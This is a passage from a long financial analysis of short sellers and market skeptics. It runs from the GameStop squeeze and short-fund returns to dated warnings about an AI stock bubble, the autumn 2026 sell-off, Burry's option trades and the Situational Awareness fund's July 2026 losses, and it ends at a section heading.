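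GameStop shares ended 2020 at $18.84. Small investors who had met on Reddit then bought heavily, some of them to hurt short sellers. The price closed at $147.98 on January 26, 2021 and at $347.51 the next day. A short position worth 5% of a fund's capital at the start of the month would have lost 34% of that capital by January 26, about when the hedge fund Melvin Capital said it had closed its position.

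Melvin began the year with about $12.5 billion and lost 53% in January, partly on other shares it had shorted. The investment firms Citadel and Point72 put in $2.75 billion, leaving Melvin with a little over $8 billion. Recovering from a 53% loss takes a 113% gain, and hedge funds usually can't charge performance fees until clients have recovered their losses. After the fund lost money again in early 2022, Plotkin decided to close it.

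Enthusiastic buyers caused most of the losses, although people usually call this episode a short squeeze. Short interest had passed 100% of the float, as it had with Palm. But SEC staff reported in October 2021 that short sellers buying back shares made up only a small part of the purchases, and that the price stayed high after they had finished.

Plotkin was right about the shops. GameStop's sales fell from $5.1 billion in its 2020 financial year to $3.8 billion in 2024. But the company raised its fundamental value by selling new shares at inflated prices. By February 2025 it had $4.8 billion in cash, or about $43 per share before adjusting for a four-for-one split. On the same basis, the share price at the end of 2020 was $18.84. If a short seller had sold at that price, GameStop would have had to trade at less than half the value of its cash for them to break even. An AI company with expensive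 shares can raise money in the same way.

### Conditions for a bet that pays

| Investor | Forecast | Bet | Whose money | Wait | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Technology stocks would collapse and cheap shares recover | Owned cheap shares, shorted expensive ones | Clients', on three and later six months' notice | About 18 months | Losses and withdrawals |
| Druckenmiller, 1999 | Internet stocks would fall | Short sale | Clients' and Soros's | About six weeks | He gave up |
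| GMO | US shares were too expensive | Sold them | Clients' | More than two years to the peak | The crash |
| Scion | Subprime loans made in 2005 would default | Credit default swaps | Clients', with withdrawals restricted | About two years | Defaults in 2007 |
| Melvin | GameStop would lose customers to downloads | Short sale and puts | Clients' | Six years, mostly profitable | A sudden price rise |

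The investors who still held their positions when prices fell had limited what a further rise could cost them. At most, Scion could lose its premiums and GMO's clients could miss out on gains. Druckenmiller and Melvin sold short, so their potential losses had no limit. A limit lets an investor calculate in advance how long the money will last, but it doesn't make the bet profitable, as repeated purchases of puts show.

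Committed capital also helped, if the commitment was long enough. Tiger's six-month notice period for withdrawals was much too short, while Burry's side pocket had no fixed end. Hoare's Bank had no outside investors in its trades, so its partners could trade as they liked. But secure funding doesn't stop skeptics from losing patience themselves. Druckenmiller closed his short a year too soon even though his clients weren't leaving.

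Scion also knew roughly when its bet would be tested, because the mortgage contracts set the month when payments would rise. Thomas Guy's call options had an expiry date, but it only limited how long he could wait and put no pressure on the price of South Sea stock. Even the prices of linked securities don't always converge by a predictable date. Franzoni's lecture notes summarize a study of 82 cases like that of 3Com and Palm, in which a parent company traded for less than its stake in a subsidiary. In about 30% of them, the prices never converged in the way an arbitrageur needed. The average wait was 236 days, and the longest was 2,796.

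An identifiable trigger lets an investor check a forecast before the price moves. Burry could follow the rate of missed mortgage payments month by month. The closest equivalent in the dot-com boom was how much cash companies had left. On March 20, 2000, the financial weekly Barron's published a list of internet companies and estimated that at least 51 would run out of money within a year. A skeptic who had tracked those figures could have named a failure to raise more cash as the event that would expose an overpriced company. Robertson named no such event in his letter and predicted only that the pyramid would collapse under its own excess.

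GMO had neither a date nor a trigger, but its call eventually paid off. So a skeptic who can afford to wait, and whose bet costs little to maintain, may not need either. A date or a trigger is worth more when waiting costs more. But five cases are too few to establish four conditions, especially when anyone choosing the cases already knows how they ended.

### Average returns of short sellers

Stories about skeptics are a selected sample. Suppose 100 investors each spend $1 million on bets that have a 5% chance of paying tenfold. About five of them will make a fortune, and some may become the subject of a book, but the group will lose about half its money. The famous failures are selected too. Hardly anyone tells the story of Omega Advisors, one of the five largest managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample, which also held relatively few technology stocks but stayed in business for many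 years afterwards.

The average results of funds that specialize in short selling are a better guide. These are the yearly returns of Credit Suisse's index of such hedge funds around the dot-com crash, alongside those of the S&P 500, including dividends, and US Treasury bills.

| | Short-selling funds | S&P 500 | Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | −6% | +29% | +5% |
| 1999 | −14% | +21% | +5% |
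| 2000 | +16% | −9% | +6% |
| 2001 | −4% | −12% | +4% |
| 2002 | +18% | −22% | +2% |
| All five years | +6% | −3% | +23% |

These five years should have suited short sellers, since they included one of the largest crashes on record. The funds beat the stock market, but their clients would have earned almost four times as much in Treasury bills. When the market recovered in 2003, the funds lost 33%, far more than they had gained over the five years. From the start of 1994 to the end of 2010, the funds' index lost about half its value.

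That record doesn't mean short sellers were bad at finding overpriced shares. Shares usually rise, so anyone who is always short is at a disadvantage. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated a β of −1 for these funds, meaning they tended to lose 1% when the market rose 1%. Shorting the S&P 500 from 1994 to 2010, resetting the position each January and earning interest on all the cash, would have lost about 60%. The funds did somewhat better, even after fees.

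Studies of individual shares have found similar results. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang found in *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (2008) that heavily shorted shares on the New York Stock Exchange underperformed lightly shorted ones by about 1.2% over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk. An investor can profit from that difference by owning the lightly shorted shares and shorting the others, which removes most of the handicap. Tiger's strategy had the same structure, but it failed when expensive shares beat cheap ones for a year and a half.

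## Public forecasts that AI stocks would fall, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can compare a skeptic's dated public warning with later prices, whether or not the skeptic bet on it. For AI stocks, the record of such warnings starts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table tracks Nvidia and the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Nvidia's prices are adjusted for its ten-for-one share split in 2024.

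| Date | Nasdaq 100 | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 12,000 | $17 |
| End of 2023 | 16,800 | $50 |
| End of 2024 | 21,000 | $134 |
| April 2025 (lowest closes) | 17,100 | $94 |
| End of 2025 | 25,200 | $187 |
| Early October 2026 (peak) | about 31,400 | about $235 |
| November 2026 (low) | about 25,100 | about $125 |
| December 4, 2026 | 26,900 | about $139 |

The peaks and lows for 2026 are estimates based on reported percentage falls and market values. The index reached its low during trading on November 25, and the figure for Nvidia is its close on November 20.

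Nvidia had already fallen sharply several times. It lost 27% between June and August 2024, and 17% on January 27, 2025, when investors worried that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply. By April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs pushed down the whole market, it was 37% below its January high. A skeptic could have claimed to be right after each fall, but each time Nvidia passed its old high less than six months after setting it.

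### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Chip and memory stocks dropped in July 2026, but the Nasdaq 100 set a record in early October. By November 2, the index had fallen at least 10% from a recent peak for the third time that year, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, said investors had assumed for years that all money spent on AI was well spent, but were starting to question this.

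One reason was that AI spending had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Several candidates who opposed new data centers also won in the November midterm elections, which made limits on construction more likely.

Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The shares dropped 9.7% on November 12, according to the Associated Press's *Drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on US market after Huang's resignation* (2026). Five days later Nvidia reported excellent results and raised its revenue outlook, but the shares kept falling. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reported a 14% drop on November 20, the day Reuters revealed that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. That left the shares more than 47% below their October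 peak. They rose 31% on November 23, when the board reinstated Huang, but had fallen to about $142 two days later, according to Tangermann's *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen Far Below* (2026).

On November 25 the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October high, a loss of more than $8.5 trillion in market value. Stocks recovered most of that day's losses before the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). AI wasn't the only worry; Betz (2026) also mentions new inflation figures and tariff proposals in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*.

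AI stocks fell again on December 4, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. But an hour before the close, more stocks in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 ended the day at about 26,890, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). That was 14% below its peak but 6% above where it started the year.

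Journalists attach causes to price moves afterwards, so these explanations are only suggestive. But the scandal at Nvidia can't account for most of the decline in the index. Nvidia contributed about 23% of the fall between the October peak and November 25, and Nvidia and five other chip companies together contributed more than 60%. Nvidia had already lost about a quarter of its value before Huang resigned, although the first reports about his conduct had appeared by then.

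### Eight dated warnings

Each warning in the next table came from a named forecaster on a known date, received wide press coverage, and concerned the prices of AI stocks or the profits needed to support them. No forecaster appears twice. The list covers banks, investors, official bodies and one prominent AI critic, but it isn't a random sample. The last three columns give the change in Nvidia's price since the warning. For the two warnings made when markets were closed, the starting price is the previous close.

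| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Nasdaq 100 | Nvidia | October 2026 peak | November 2026 low | December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2023 | Michael Hartnett, Bank of America | AI is in a "baby bubble" | 13,800 | $31 | +650% | +300% | +345% |
| March 11, 2024 | Jeremy Grantham, GMO | The AI bubble will probably deflate, at least for a while | 18,000 | $86 | +174% | +46% | +62% |
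| June 25, 2024 | Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs | $1 trillion of AI spending won't earn an adequate return | 19,700 | $126 | +86% | −1% | +10% |
| August 3, 2024 | Gary Marcus, AI critic | The generative AI bubble may be about to collapse | 18,400 | $107 | +119% | +17% | +30% |
| July 16, 2025 | Torsten Slok, Apollo | The ten largest US companies are more overvalued than in the 1990s | 22,900 | $171 | +37% | −27% | −19% |
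| October 8, 2025 | Bank of England | The risk of a sharp market correction has risen | 25,100 | $189 | +24% | −34% | −26% |
| November 10, 2025 | Michael Burry | Cloud companies overstate profits by writing off chips too slowly | 25,600 | $199 | +18% | −37% | −30% |
| January 19, 2026 | International Monetary Fund | Disappointment about AI could cause a market correction | 25,500 | $186 | +26% | −33% | −25% |

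An investor who shorted Nvidia on any of these dates would have been in profit at some point, before costs. After Hartnett's warning, the short was profitable for only three trading days, by at most about 2%. Nvidia then jumped 24% in a day on a strong sales forecast and never fell back to its price at the time of the warning. A short opened at Grantham's warning was up 11% in April 2024. Shorts opened at Covello's and Marcus's warnings were up 25% and 12% in April 2025, during a slump caused by tariffs.

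On December 4, 2026, a short on Nvidia opened on any of the last four warning dates was in profit, but one opened on any of the first four was not. A short on the Nasdaq 100 opened on any of the eight dates would have been losing money. Between each warning and the October peak, both Nvidia and the index rose by more than 15%, enough to trigger a margin call on a short opened with the minimum US deposit.

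Most of these forecasters didn't recommend short selling. Covello doubted that AI would pay for itself, but he thought bubbles can take a long time to burst, and he advised investors to keep their shares in the companies supplying AI infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice until October 2026 did very well. The Bank of England described a risk to the financial system but didn't predict that prices would fall.

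Hartnett wrote that bubbles start with easy money and end when central banks raise interest rates. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December 2026, which seems to support him. But the Fed also raised it in July 2023, two months after his warning, and AI stocks kept climbing for years.

The recent warnings look best partly because of their timing. When a stock loses nearly half its price after a four-year climb, it falls below its most recent prices but stays above earlier ones. The later skeptics didn't necessarily understand AI companies better than the earlier ones did.

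### Which claims about the business came true

Forecasts that AI revenue would stay small have failed, but it is still unclear whether revenue will cover spending on chips and data centers. In June 2024, *AI's $600B Question*, by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that paying for one year's chips would take $600 billion of revenue. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected yearly sales of $150 billion because chips are only about half the cost of a data center. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. OpenAI, the best-known seller of AI services, was bringing in $3.4 billion a year at the time.

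By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, almost 15 times as much. But Nvidia was selling $96 billion a quarter, which by the same method put the required revenue at about $1.5 trillion. The required revenue had grown by more than $900 billion, while OpenAI's revenue had grown by less than $50 billion. The true gap is smaller than this comparison implies, because other companies also sell AI services and some benefits, such as better-targeted advertising, are not counted as AI revenue.

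OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought this challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially. But he suspected that customers were moving to other suppliers, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing healthily. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day, which fits his view. Two months of flat revenue at one company can't show whether demand is slowing across the industry.

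Skeptics who expected companies to cut their spending did worst. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $150 billion in 2023 and about $400 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centers. Nvidia's revenue comes from this spending, so the company could prosper for years even if its customers were wasting their money. On January 1, 2025, Marcus himself predicted that profits from AI models would remain modest or nonexistent that year while chipmakers continued to do well. Nvidia's stock rose 39% in 2025.

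Doubts about profits have a mixed record. The negative cash flow at three of the largest cloud and advertising companies supports the skeptics, but a company can have negative cash flow and a large profit in the same year. If a company buys $60 billion of chips, it pays at once but spreads the expense over the chips' expected life in its accounts. The yearly expense is $10 billion if the chips are expected to last six years and $20 billion if they are expected to last three. A company that made $30 billion before this expense would report a profit of $20 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

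Burry warned that the big cloud companies were assuming their chips would last too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, because Nvidia's rapid new releases make older chips obsolete. The companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for three-year-old chip designs at within 5% of the original price. This is evidence against Burry's claim, but chips were scarce at the time, which made old ones easy to rent out. A fall in demand would be a better test. If old chips then lost most of their rental income, he would have been right about their lifetimes.

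People adopted AI faster than most skeptics expected. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million two years later. Businesses had more trouble profiting from AI. In August 2025, a report from MIT's Project NANDA found that 95% of organizations had gained no measurable return from generative AI. The report drew on only about 50 interviews and 150 survey responses, and many of the projects were new, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to what companies eventually earned.

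Forecasts that the technology would stop improving have mostly failed. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and progress has since sped up. Marcus's complaint that models state falsehoods with confidence has held up better.

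Better technology doesn't guarantee profits, though. If several companies can build equally good models, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers.

### Were prices as high as in 2000?

Cisco, which made networking equipment for the internet, is the usual comparison for Nvidia. At its peak in March 2000, Cisco was worth about $550 billion, roughly 200 times its profit for that financial year. In November 2026 Nvidia was worth $3.03 trillion. Its profit was 56% of sales in the year to January 2025. If that margin still held, sales of $96 billion a quarter would produce a yearly profit of about $215 billion, and the company would be trading at 14 times profit. At October's peak the ratio was about 27.

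These ratios imply very different growth. Suppose investors require 10% a year, a company pays out all its profit, and the profit grows at a constant rate forever. The price is then justified if

growth rate = 10% − (profit ÷ price).

| | Price ÷ yearly profit | Growth needed forever |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | about 200 | 9.5% a year |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | about 27 | 6.2% a year |
| Nvidia, November 20, 2026 | about 14 | 2.9% a year |

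No company can grow 9.5% a year forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy. Even 6.2% is too fast over the very long run, although several years of faster growth at the start would make up for slower growth later. The November price required very little growth. In the middle of that month, International Business Times' *Is Nvidia Stock Still a Buy?* (2026) had described the shares as the cheapest since 2012, before they lost nearly another quarter of their value.

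Nvidia's investors had paid for growth and received it, which is the strongest evidence that its price was reasonable. In the dot-com boom, by contrast, many companies had no profit, and even Cisco's shareholders were paying mostly for profits decades away.

A low ratio can mislead, however, when profits are unusually high. Some of Nvidia's customers can no longer fund their chip purchases from their own operations. If they cut their orders and Nvidia's profit halved, the November price would be 28 times the new profit. Shares in chipmakers have often looked cheapest just before a slump, because investors expected a fall in profits that the latest accounts didn't yet show. A successful business can also be a bad investment. Cisco's sales tripled in 25 years, but its shares didn't close above their 2000 peak until December 2025.

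The market as a whole looked more expensive than Nvidia. Robert Shiller's popular measure divides prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. In late 2025 it was around 40, close to its 1999 record of 44. Averaging smooths out booms and recessions, but it also makes companies that have just grown quickly look expensive. A company that earned $1 a share for nine years and $10 in the tenth has average earnings of $1.90. At $150 a share, it trades at 15 times its latest earnings and 79 times its average. Investors who think the $10 will last should use the first ratio, while those who think it's a peak should use something nearer the second.

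### Telling an early forecast from a wrong one

Skeptics whose forecasts haven't come true usually say they were early. One way to test this is to compare the change in the share price with the change in profits since the forecast. If the price doubled because profits doubled, the skeptic underestimated the company. If the price doubled while profits stayed flat, the mispricing may have grown, and the skeptic may well have been early.

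On this test, anyone who thought Nvidia overpriced in May 2023 was wrong. By November 2026 its share price had quadrupled, but its quarterly sales had risen 13-fold, from $7.2 billion to $96 billion. A buyer at $31 who wanted a return of 10% a year needed the shares to reach about $44 by then, and even after the crash they traded at nearly three times that.

Covello's warning is harder to judge. Nvidia was worth about $3.1 trillion in June 2024 and $3.03 trillion on November 20, 2026, although its quarterly sales rose from $26 billion to $96 billion in between. Investors who bought on the day of the warning had made about 10% by December 4, roughly what Treasury bills paid. Even those who correctly predicted the company's growth earned almost nothing extra for the risk, which suggests that the June 2024 price already reflected expectations of a great deal of growth.

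One could check all eight warnings by discounting a later share price at 10% a year back to the date of each warning. Nvidia's price of $139 on December 4 was worth about $110 in June 2024, less than the $126 that buyers paid then, so Covello seems to have been right. Five of the eight warnings were correct by this method (Covello's and the four from July 2025 onward). But an analyst who did the same calculation in early October, when Nvidia was at $235, would have concluded that all eight were wrong. The results for five forecasts changed within two months, even though Nvidia's reported sales had improved. The method assumes that the latest price is right, which is what skeptics and their opponents disagree about.

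It also matters whether prices fell for the reason the skeptic gave. Nvidia's 7.8% drop on December 4 followed a delay to its quarterly report, which the company blamed on "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the filing indicated no misstatement in the accounts. A forecaster who had predicted weak demand for AI shouldn't get credit for that drop. The falls in Oracle and CoreWeave on the same day are better evidence for such a forecast, because they followed news about OpenAI's revenue.

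A skeptic who names a business result in advance makes it much easier to judge whether they understood the business. Forecasts such as "Alphabet will cut its investment in 2027" or "three-year-old chips will rent for less than half their original price" can prove true or false whichever way the share price moves.

### How much should a crash change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone initially thinks AI stocks are as likely to be in a bubble as not. They also think that, if the stocks haven't crashed yet, the chance of a crash in any given year is 30% with a bubble and 8% without one, because fairly priced shares sometimes crash too.

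Three years pass without a crash. The probability of this is 0.7³, or 0.343, if there is a bubble, and 0.92³, or 0.779, if there isn't. The probability of a bubble is now

0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.779) = 31%.

If a crash comes in the fourth year, the bubble's 31% is multiplied by 0.30 and the other 69% by 0.08. The new probability is

(0.306 × 0.30) ÷ (0.306 × 0.30 + 0.694 × 0.08) = 62%.

| Years without a crash | Probability of a bubble | Probability if a crash comes the next year |
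|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 79% |
| 1 | 43% | 74% |
| 2 | 37% | 68% |
| 3 | 31% | 62% |
| 4 | 25% | 56% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% |

A crash is good evidence for a bubble, but the quiet years before it were evidence against one. After five quiet years, a crash only brings the probability of a bubble back to about where it began. Skeptics tend to remember the crash and forget the quiet years, and optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating three good years as proof that there is no bubble.

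A skeptic could reasonably reply that 30% is too high because bubbles often last a long time. But if a bubble has a lower chance of crashing each year, both quiet years and a crash are weaker evidence about whether there is one. At 10%, three quiet years lower the probability of a bubble only from 50% to 48%, and a crash then raises it only to 54%. Someone who says that the bubble could last another decade therefore can't also treat its eventual collapse as strong evidence that they were right.

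For AI stocks, the probability also depends on what counts as a crash. If 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the quiet years, 2026 is the fourth year. Nvidia's 47% fall would pass the 40% threshold that Greenwood and colleagues used for industries, and counting it as a crash gives a probability of 62%. The Nasdaq 100 fell only 20%. If that fall doesn't count as a crash and nothing worse happens before the end of December, 2026 is another quiet year and the probability is 25%. The 62% figure is probably too high even for someone who accepts these hazards, because part of Nvidia's fall came from a scandal that could have happened with or without a bubble.

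### Scoring a warning without a trade

None of the eight warnings, as worded in the table, can receive a proper score, because none combines a deadline, a probability and a definition of the event. "The risk has risen" and "may be about to collapse" are both compatible with any outcome, although a reader of the second might fairly expect something to happen within a few months.

The research firm Capital Economics came closer with its mid-2024 forecast that enthusiasm for AI would keep pushing US shares up through 2025 and that the bubble would burst in 2026. US shares did rise through 2025, and AI stocks fell sharply in 2026. But the S&P 500 was still about 7% higher on December 4 than at the start of the year, so whether the second prediction was right depends on which shares it covered and how far they had to fall.

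The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose four people forecast the chance of a crash each year for four years without changing their numbers, and the crash comes in the fourth year.

| Forecast every year | Score in each quiet year | Score in the crash year | Average |
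|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.006 | 0.846 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 95% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.678 |

The person who said 95% every year has by far the worst record, but will be the famous one for having called the crash with near certainty just before it happened. The cautious skeptic who said 30% narrowly beats the optimist who said 8%, but would have lost if the crash had come two years later. Four forecasts are too few to show skill, so it helps to ask the same people about many companies and business results.

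Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket publish odds on such questions, and odds recorded before the autumn would be a useful benchmark for the skeptics' forecasts. The wording of a question can affect how it resolves. A question about whether the Nasdaq 100 would trade 20% below its record would have resolved as yes on November 25, but one that required a close at that level might not have, because the index recovered that afternoon. Nvidia had crossed a threshold of 40% below its peak close by November 20, but not one of 50%.

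Option prices give another set of odds for every large AI stock. Under the Black–Scholes formula with zero interest, an implied volatility of 40% means a chance of about 6% that a share will end the year below half its starting price. At 60% volatility the chance is about 20%. These figures tend to be somewhat too high, because investors pay extra for protection against a crash, but they are still a useful benchmark for skeptical forecasts. If Nvidia's options implied a 6% chance of its share price halving, a skeptic who put the chance at 30% was making a bold forecast, while one who gave an alarming warning but put the chance at 5% agreed with the market.

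## Investors who bet on their forecasts about AI, 2025 and 2026

Investors who trade on a forecast must choose which instrument to use, how much to bet and when, and any of these choices can make an accurate forecast lose money or an inaccurate one profitable. Michael Burry's bets against AI stocks are the best-known recent example. The hedge fund Situational Awareness bet on rapid AI progress and still ran into the financing trouble that skeptics fear.

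### What Burry paid for his puts

A regulatory filing by Burry's firm, Scion Asset Management, listed puts on Palantir worth $912 million and on Nvidia worth $187 million at the end of September 2025. Many journalists, including O'Connell (2025) in *Michael Burry, Peter Thiel, and other big investors*, reported a bearish bet of more than $1 billion.

Those figures are notional values, based on the price of the 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares that the options covered, not on what Scion paid for the options. Scion managed only about $155 million in March 2025, so it could hardly have had $1.1 billion at risk.

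Burry probably spent $13 million to $17 million on his Palantir and Nvidia puts. *‘The Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Bet $10 Million* (Small, 2025) gives a total of about $10 million. He says the Palantir puts cost $9.2 million, so that total would mean he paid less than $1 a share for the Nvidia puts, if they covered the million shares in the filing. The Nvidia puts gave him the right to sell at $110 when the shares cost about $190. The Black–Scholes formula with 40% volatility values them at $4 to $8 a share, depending on when in 2027 they expire.

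In a letter dated October 27, 2025, Burry told clients that he would return their money because his valuations had long differed from the market's. He then started a paid newsletter, Cassandra Unchained. Because the fund is closed, clients can no longer try to withdraw in the middle of a bet, as they did during his mortgage trade, and his own posts are now the main record of his trades.

His forecast covered the whole AI boom, so he had to choose which companies to bet against. In Oninvest's *'I can't short OpenAI'*, he disclosed a bet against Oracle and explained why he had shorted Nvidia but not Meta or Alphabet. Shorting either of those would also have meant betting against a strong advertising business. Krasnova's *'Fingers already on the trigger'* reports that he thought the market was mistaking large-scale testing of AI for lasting demand, and that companies were building too many data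 centers. Customers who are only testing AI also buy chips, so Nvidia's record sales don't count against that forecast. Heavy use of the data centers once they are finished could refute it.

### Doubling the bet and selling it two weeks later

The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026) outlines Burry's trades that year. Two articles from Chinese sites, 东方财富网's *大空头”Michael Burry表示* (2026) and 金融界's *大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026), give details for late November.

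| Date in 2026 | Trade |
|---|---|
| June | Announced short positions in Nvidia and other companies |
| October | Moved most of them into puts on the Nasdaq 100 and on a fund of chip stocks |
| Mid-November | Doubled the Nasdaq 100 puts |
| November 20 | Sold half of his Nvidia puts and half of his chip-fund puts, and bought Nvidia calls |
| By November 24 | Had sold 75% of the Nvidia puts, all the chip-fund puts and half of the Nasdaq 100 puts that expire in April 2027 |
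| By November 25 | Had sold the remaining Nasdaq 100 puts and kept puts only on Palantir and the insurer MetLife |

Nvidia and the Nasdaq 100 didn't peak until early October, so a short sale made in June and held until then would have been losing money. His switch to puts in October capped his losses, and the puts on indexes and funds also made him less dependent on news about any one company.

In mid-November he called a rebound in technology stocks a "bull trap", a rise that tempts buyers in just before prices fall again. *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that he compared the October high with March 2000. He was soon right about the rebound. The Nasdaq 100 was at roughly 27,500 when he doubled his puts and fell to about 25,100 on November 25.

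How much he made depends on details he didn't publish. Suppose he bought five-month puts at 27,500 and their implied volatility stayed at 30%. They would have gained about 60% if he sold at the low, but only about 13% if he sold at the close on November 23, when the index had rebounded to 26,800.

His Nvidia trades were even better timed. He sold half of those puts on November 20, the last trading day before the shares jumped 31% on Jensen Huang's return as chief executive. The calls he bought that day had doubled in value by November 25, even though the shares had by then lost more than half of that gain. Nobody could have predicted the board's decision to bring Huang back from the lifespan of AI chips or the demand for data centers, so these gains are very weak evidence of whether his forecast was right.

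He hadn't changed his mind about Nvidia's value, and he planned to short the shares again when the market was optimistic and they were close to $200, about 40% above their price at the time. The plan fits his comparison to 2000, when the Nasdaq rose about 35% between late May and mid-July in the middle of its collapse. A short seller who held on through that rise would have lost much of the profit, and one who had used borrowed money might have had to close the position.

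About 25% of his portfolio was in cash by then, much of it from profits on puts, according to 金融界's *大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026). The autumn puts evidently made money, but none of these reports gives the whole portfolio's return, and he may have lost money on the June shorts or on earlier options. He also earns money from the newsletter in which he announces his trades.

### Situational Awareness before July 2026

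In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI as capable as people might arrive within a few years. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had no experience as a professional investor. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that early backers put in roughly $225 million. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025.

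The fund bought companies that supply the AI boom, such as data-center operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers, and it shorted software companies. If AI progressed as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, it would need far more hardware and electricity, and it might replace much of the software that businesses pay for.

The fund's filing for March 2026 caused the same confusion as Burry's. It showed $13.68 billion of holdings, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) notes that $8.46 billion of this was the notional value of puts on AI chip companies. At most $5.2 billion was in shares. The puts also show that Aschenbrenner, despite his enthusiasm for AI, was betting against part of the industry.

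张 reports for Wallstreetcn, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, that Aschenbrenner's fund was up about 270% for the year by the end of May. Dina (2026) reports, in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, that his investor letter of November 24 gave a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year through September. Together these two figures imply a gain of about 439% by the end of June, because a fund that started the year at 100 would have fallen from about 539 (188.5 ÷ 0.35) to 188.5 in the third quarter.

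| End of month, 2026 | Value of $100 invested on January 1 |
|---|---|
| May | $370 |
| June | $539 |
| July | about $178 |
| September | $188.50 |

### Five days in July

AI stocks were already falling when Aschenbrenner wrote to investors on July 24. He called the decline a buying opportunity and suggested it might be a good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026).

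The fund lost on both sides of its bet because the AI stocks it owned fell while the software stocks it had shorted rose. The shorts would have offset some of the losses if all technology stocks had fallen together, but investors instead turned against the idea behind both positions.

Situational Awareness's lenders then issued what Fortune (2026) calls a "barrage of margin calls". Citadel, one of the world's largest hedge funds, bought about $16 billion of the fund's listed holdings in less than 36 hours. The price was more than 10% below the market, according to Wallstreetcn. The fund also agreed to sell its stake in Anthropic for $3.5 billion, but backed out the next morning.

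In a letter on July 30, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July and no longer had any borrowed money. He also described unfavorable trading in stocks publicly associated with the fund and compared the episode to a bank run, according to Sen and Saini (2026). His complaint is plausible, because most of the fund's holdings were listed in its public filings, and traders who expect a forced sale have a reason to sell first.

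The affected stocks rose after Citadel took over the positions. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes this rally to the removal of a forced seller. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, such forced selling pushes prices below value. But the rally doesn't prove that the stocks had been too cheap, since some of the buying may have come from short sellers taking profits.

Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie report that Citadel's stock-focused fund gained 14.2% in July. Most of that gain probably came from trades other than the purchase, because Citadel owned the new positions for only the last few days of the month. The trading firm Jane Street, another early investor in AI companies, lost $15 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

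The fund was forced to sell because of its borrowing, not because clients withdrew money. Many early investors had committed their money until at least September, but the lenders had not. When a fund has borrowed to buy shares, falling prices raise its debt relative to its own money, so it has to sell during the decline to keep that ratio from rising.

### How big was the fund, and how much had it borrowed?

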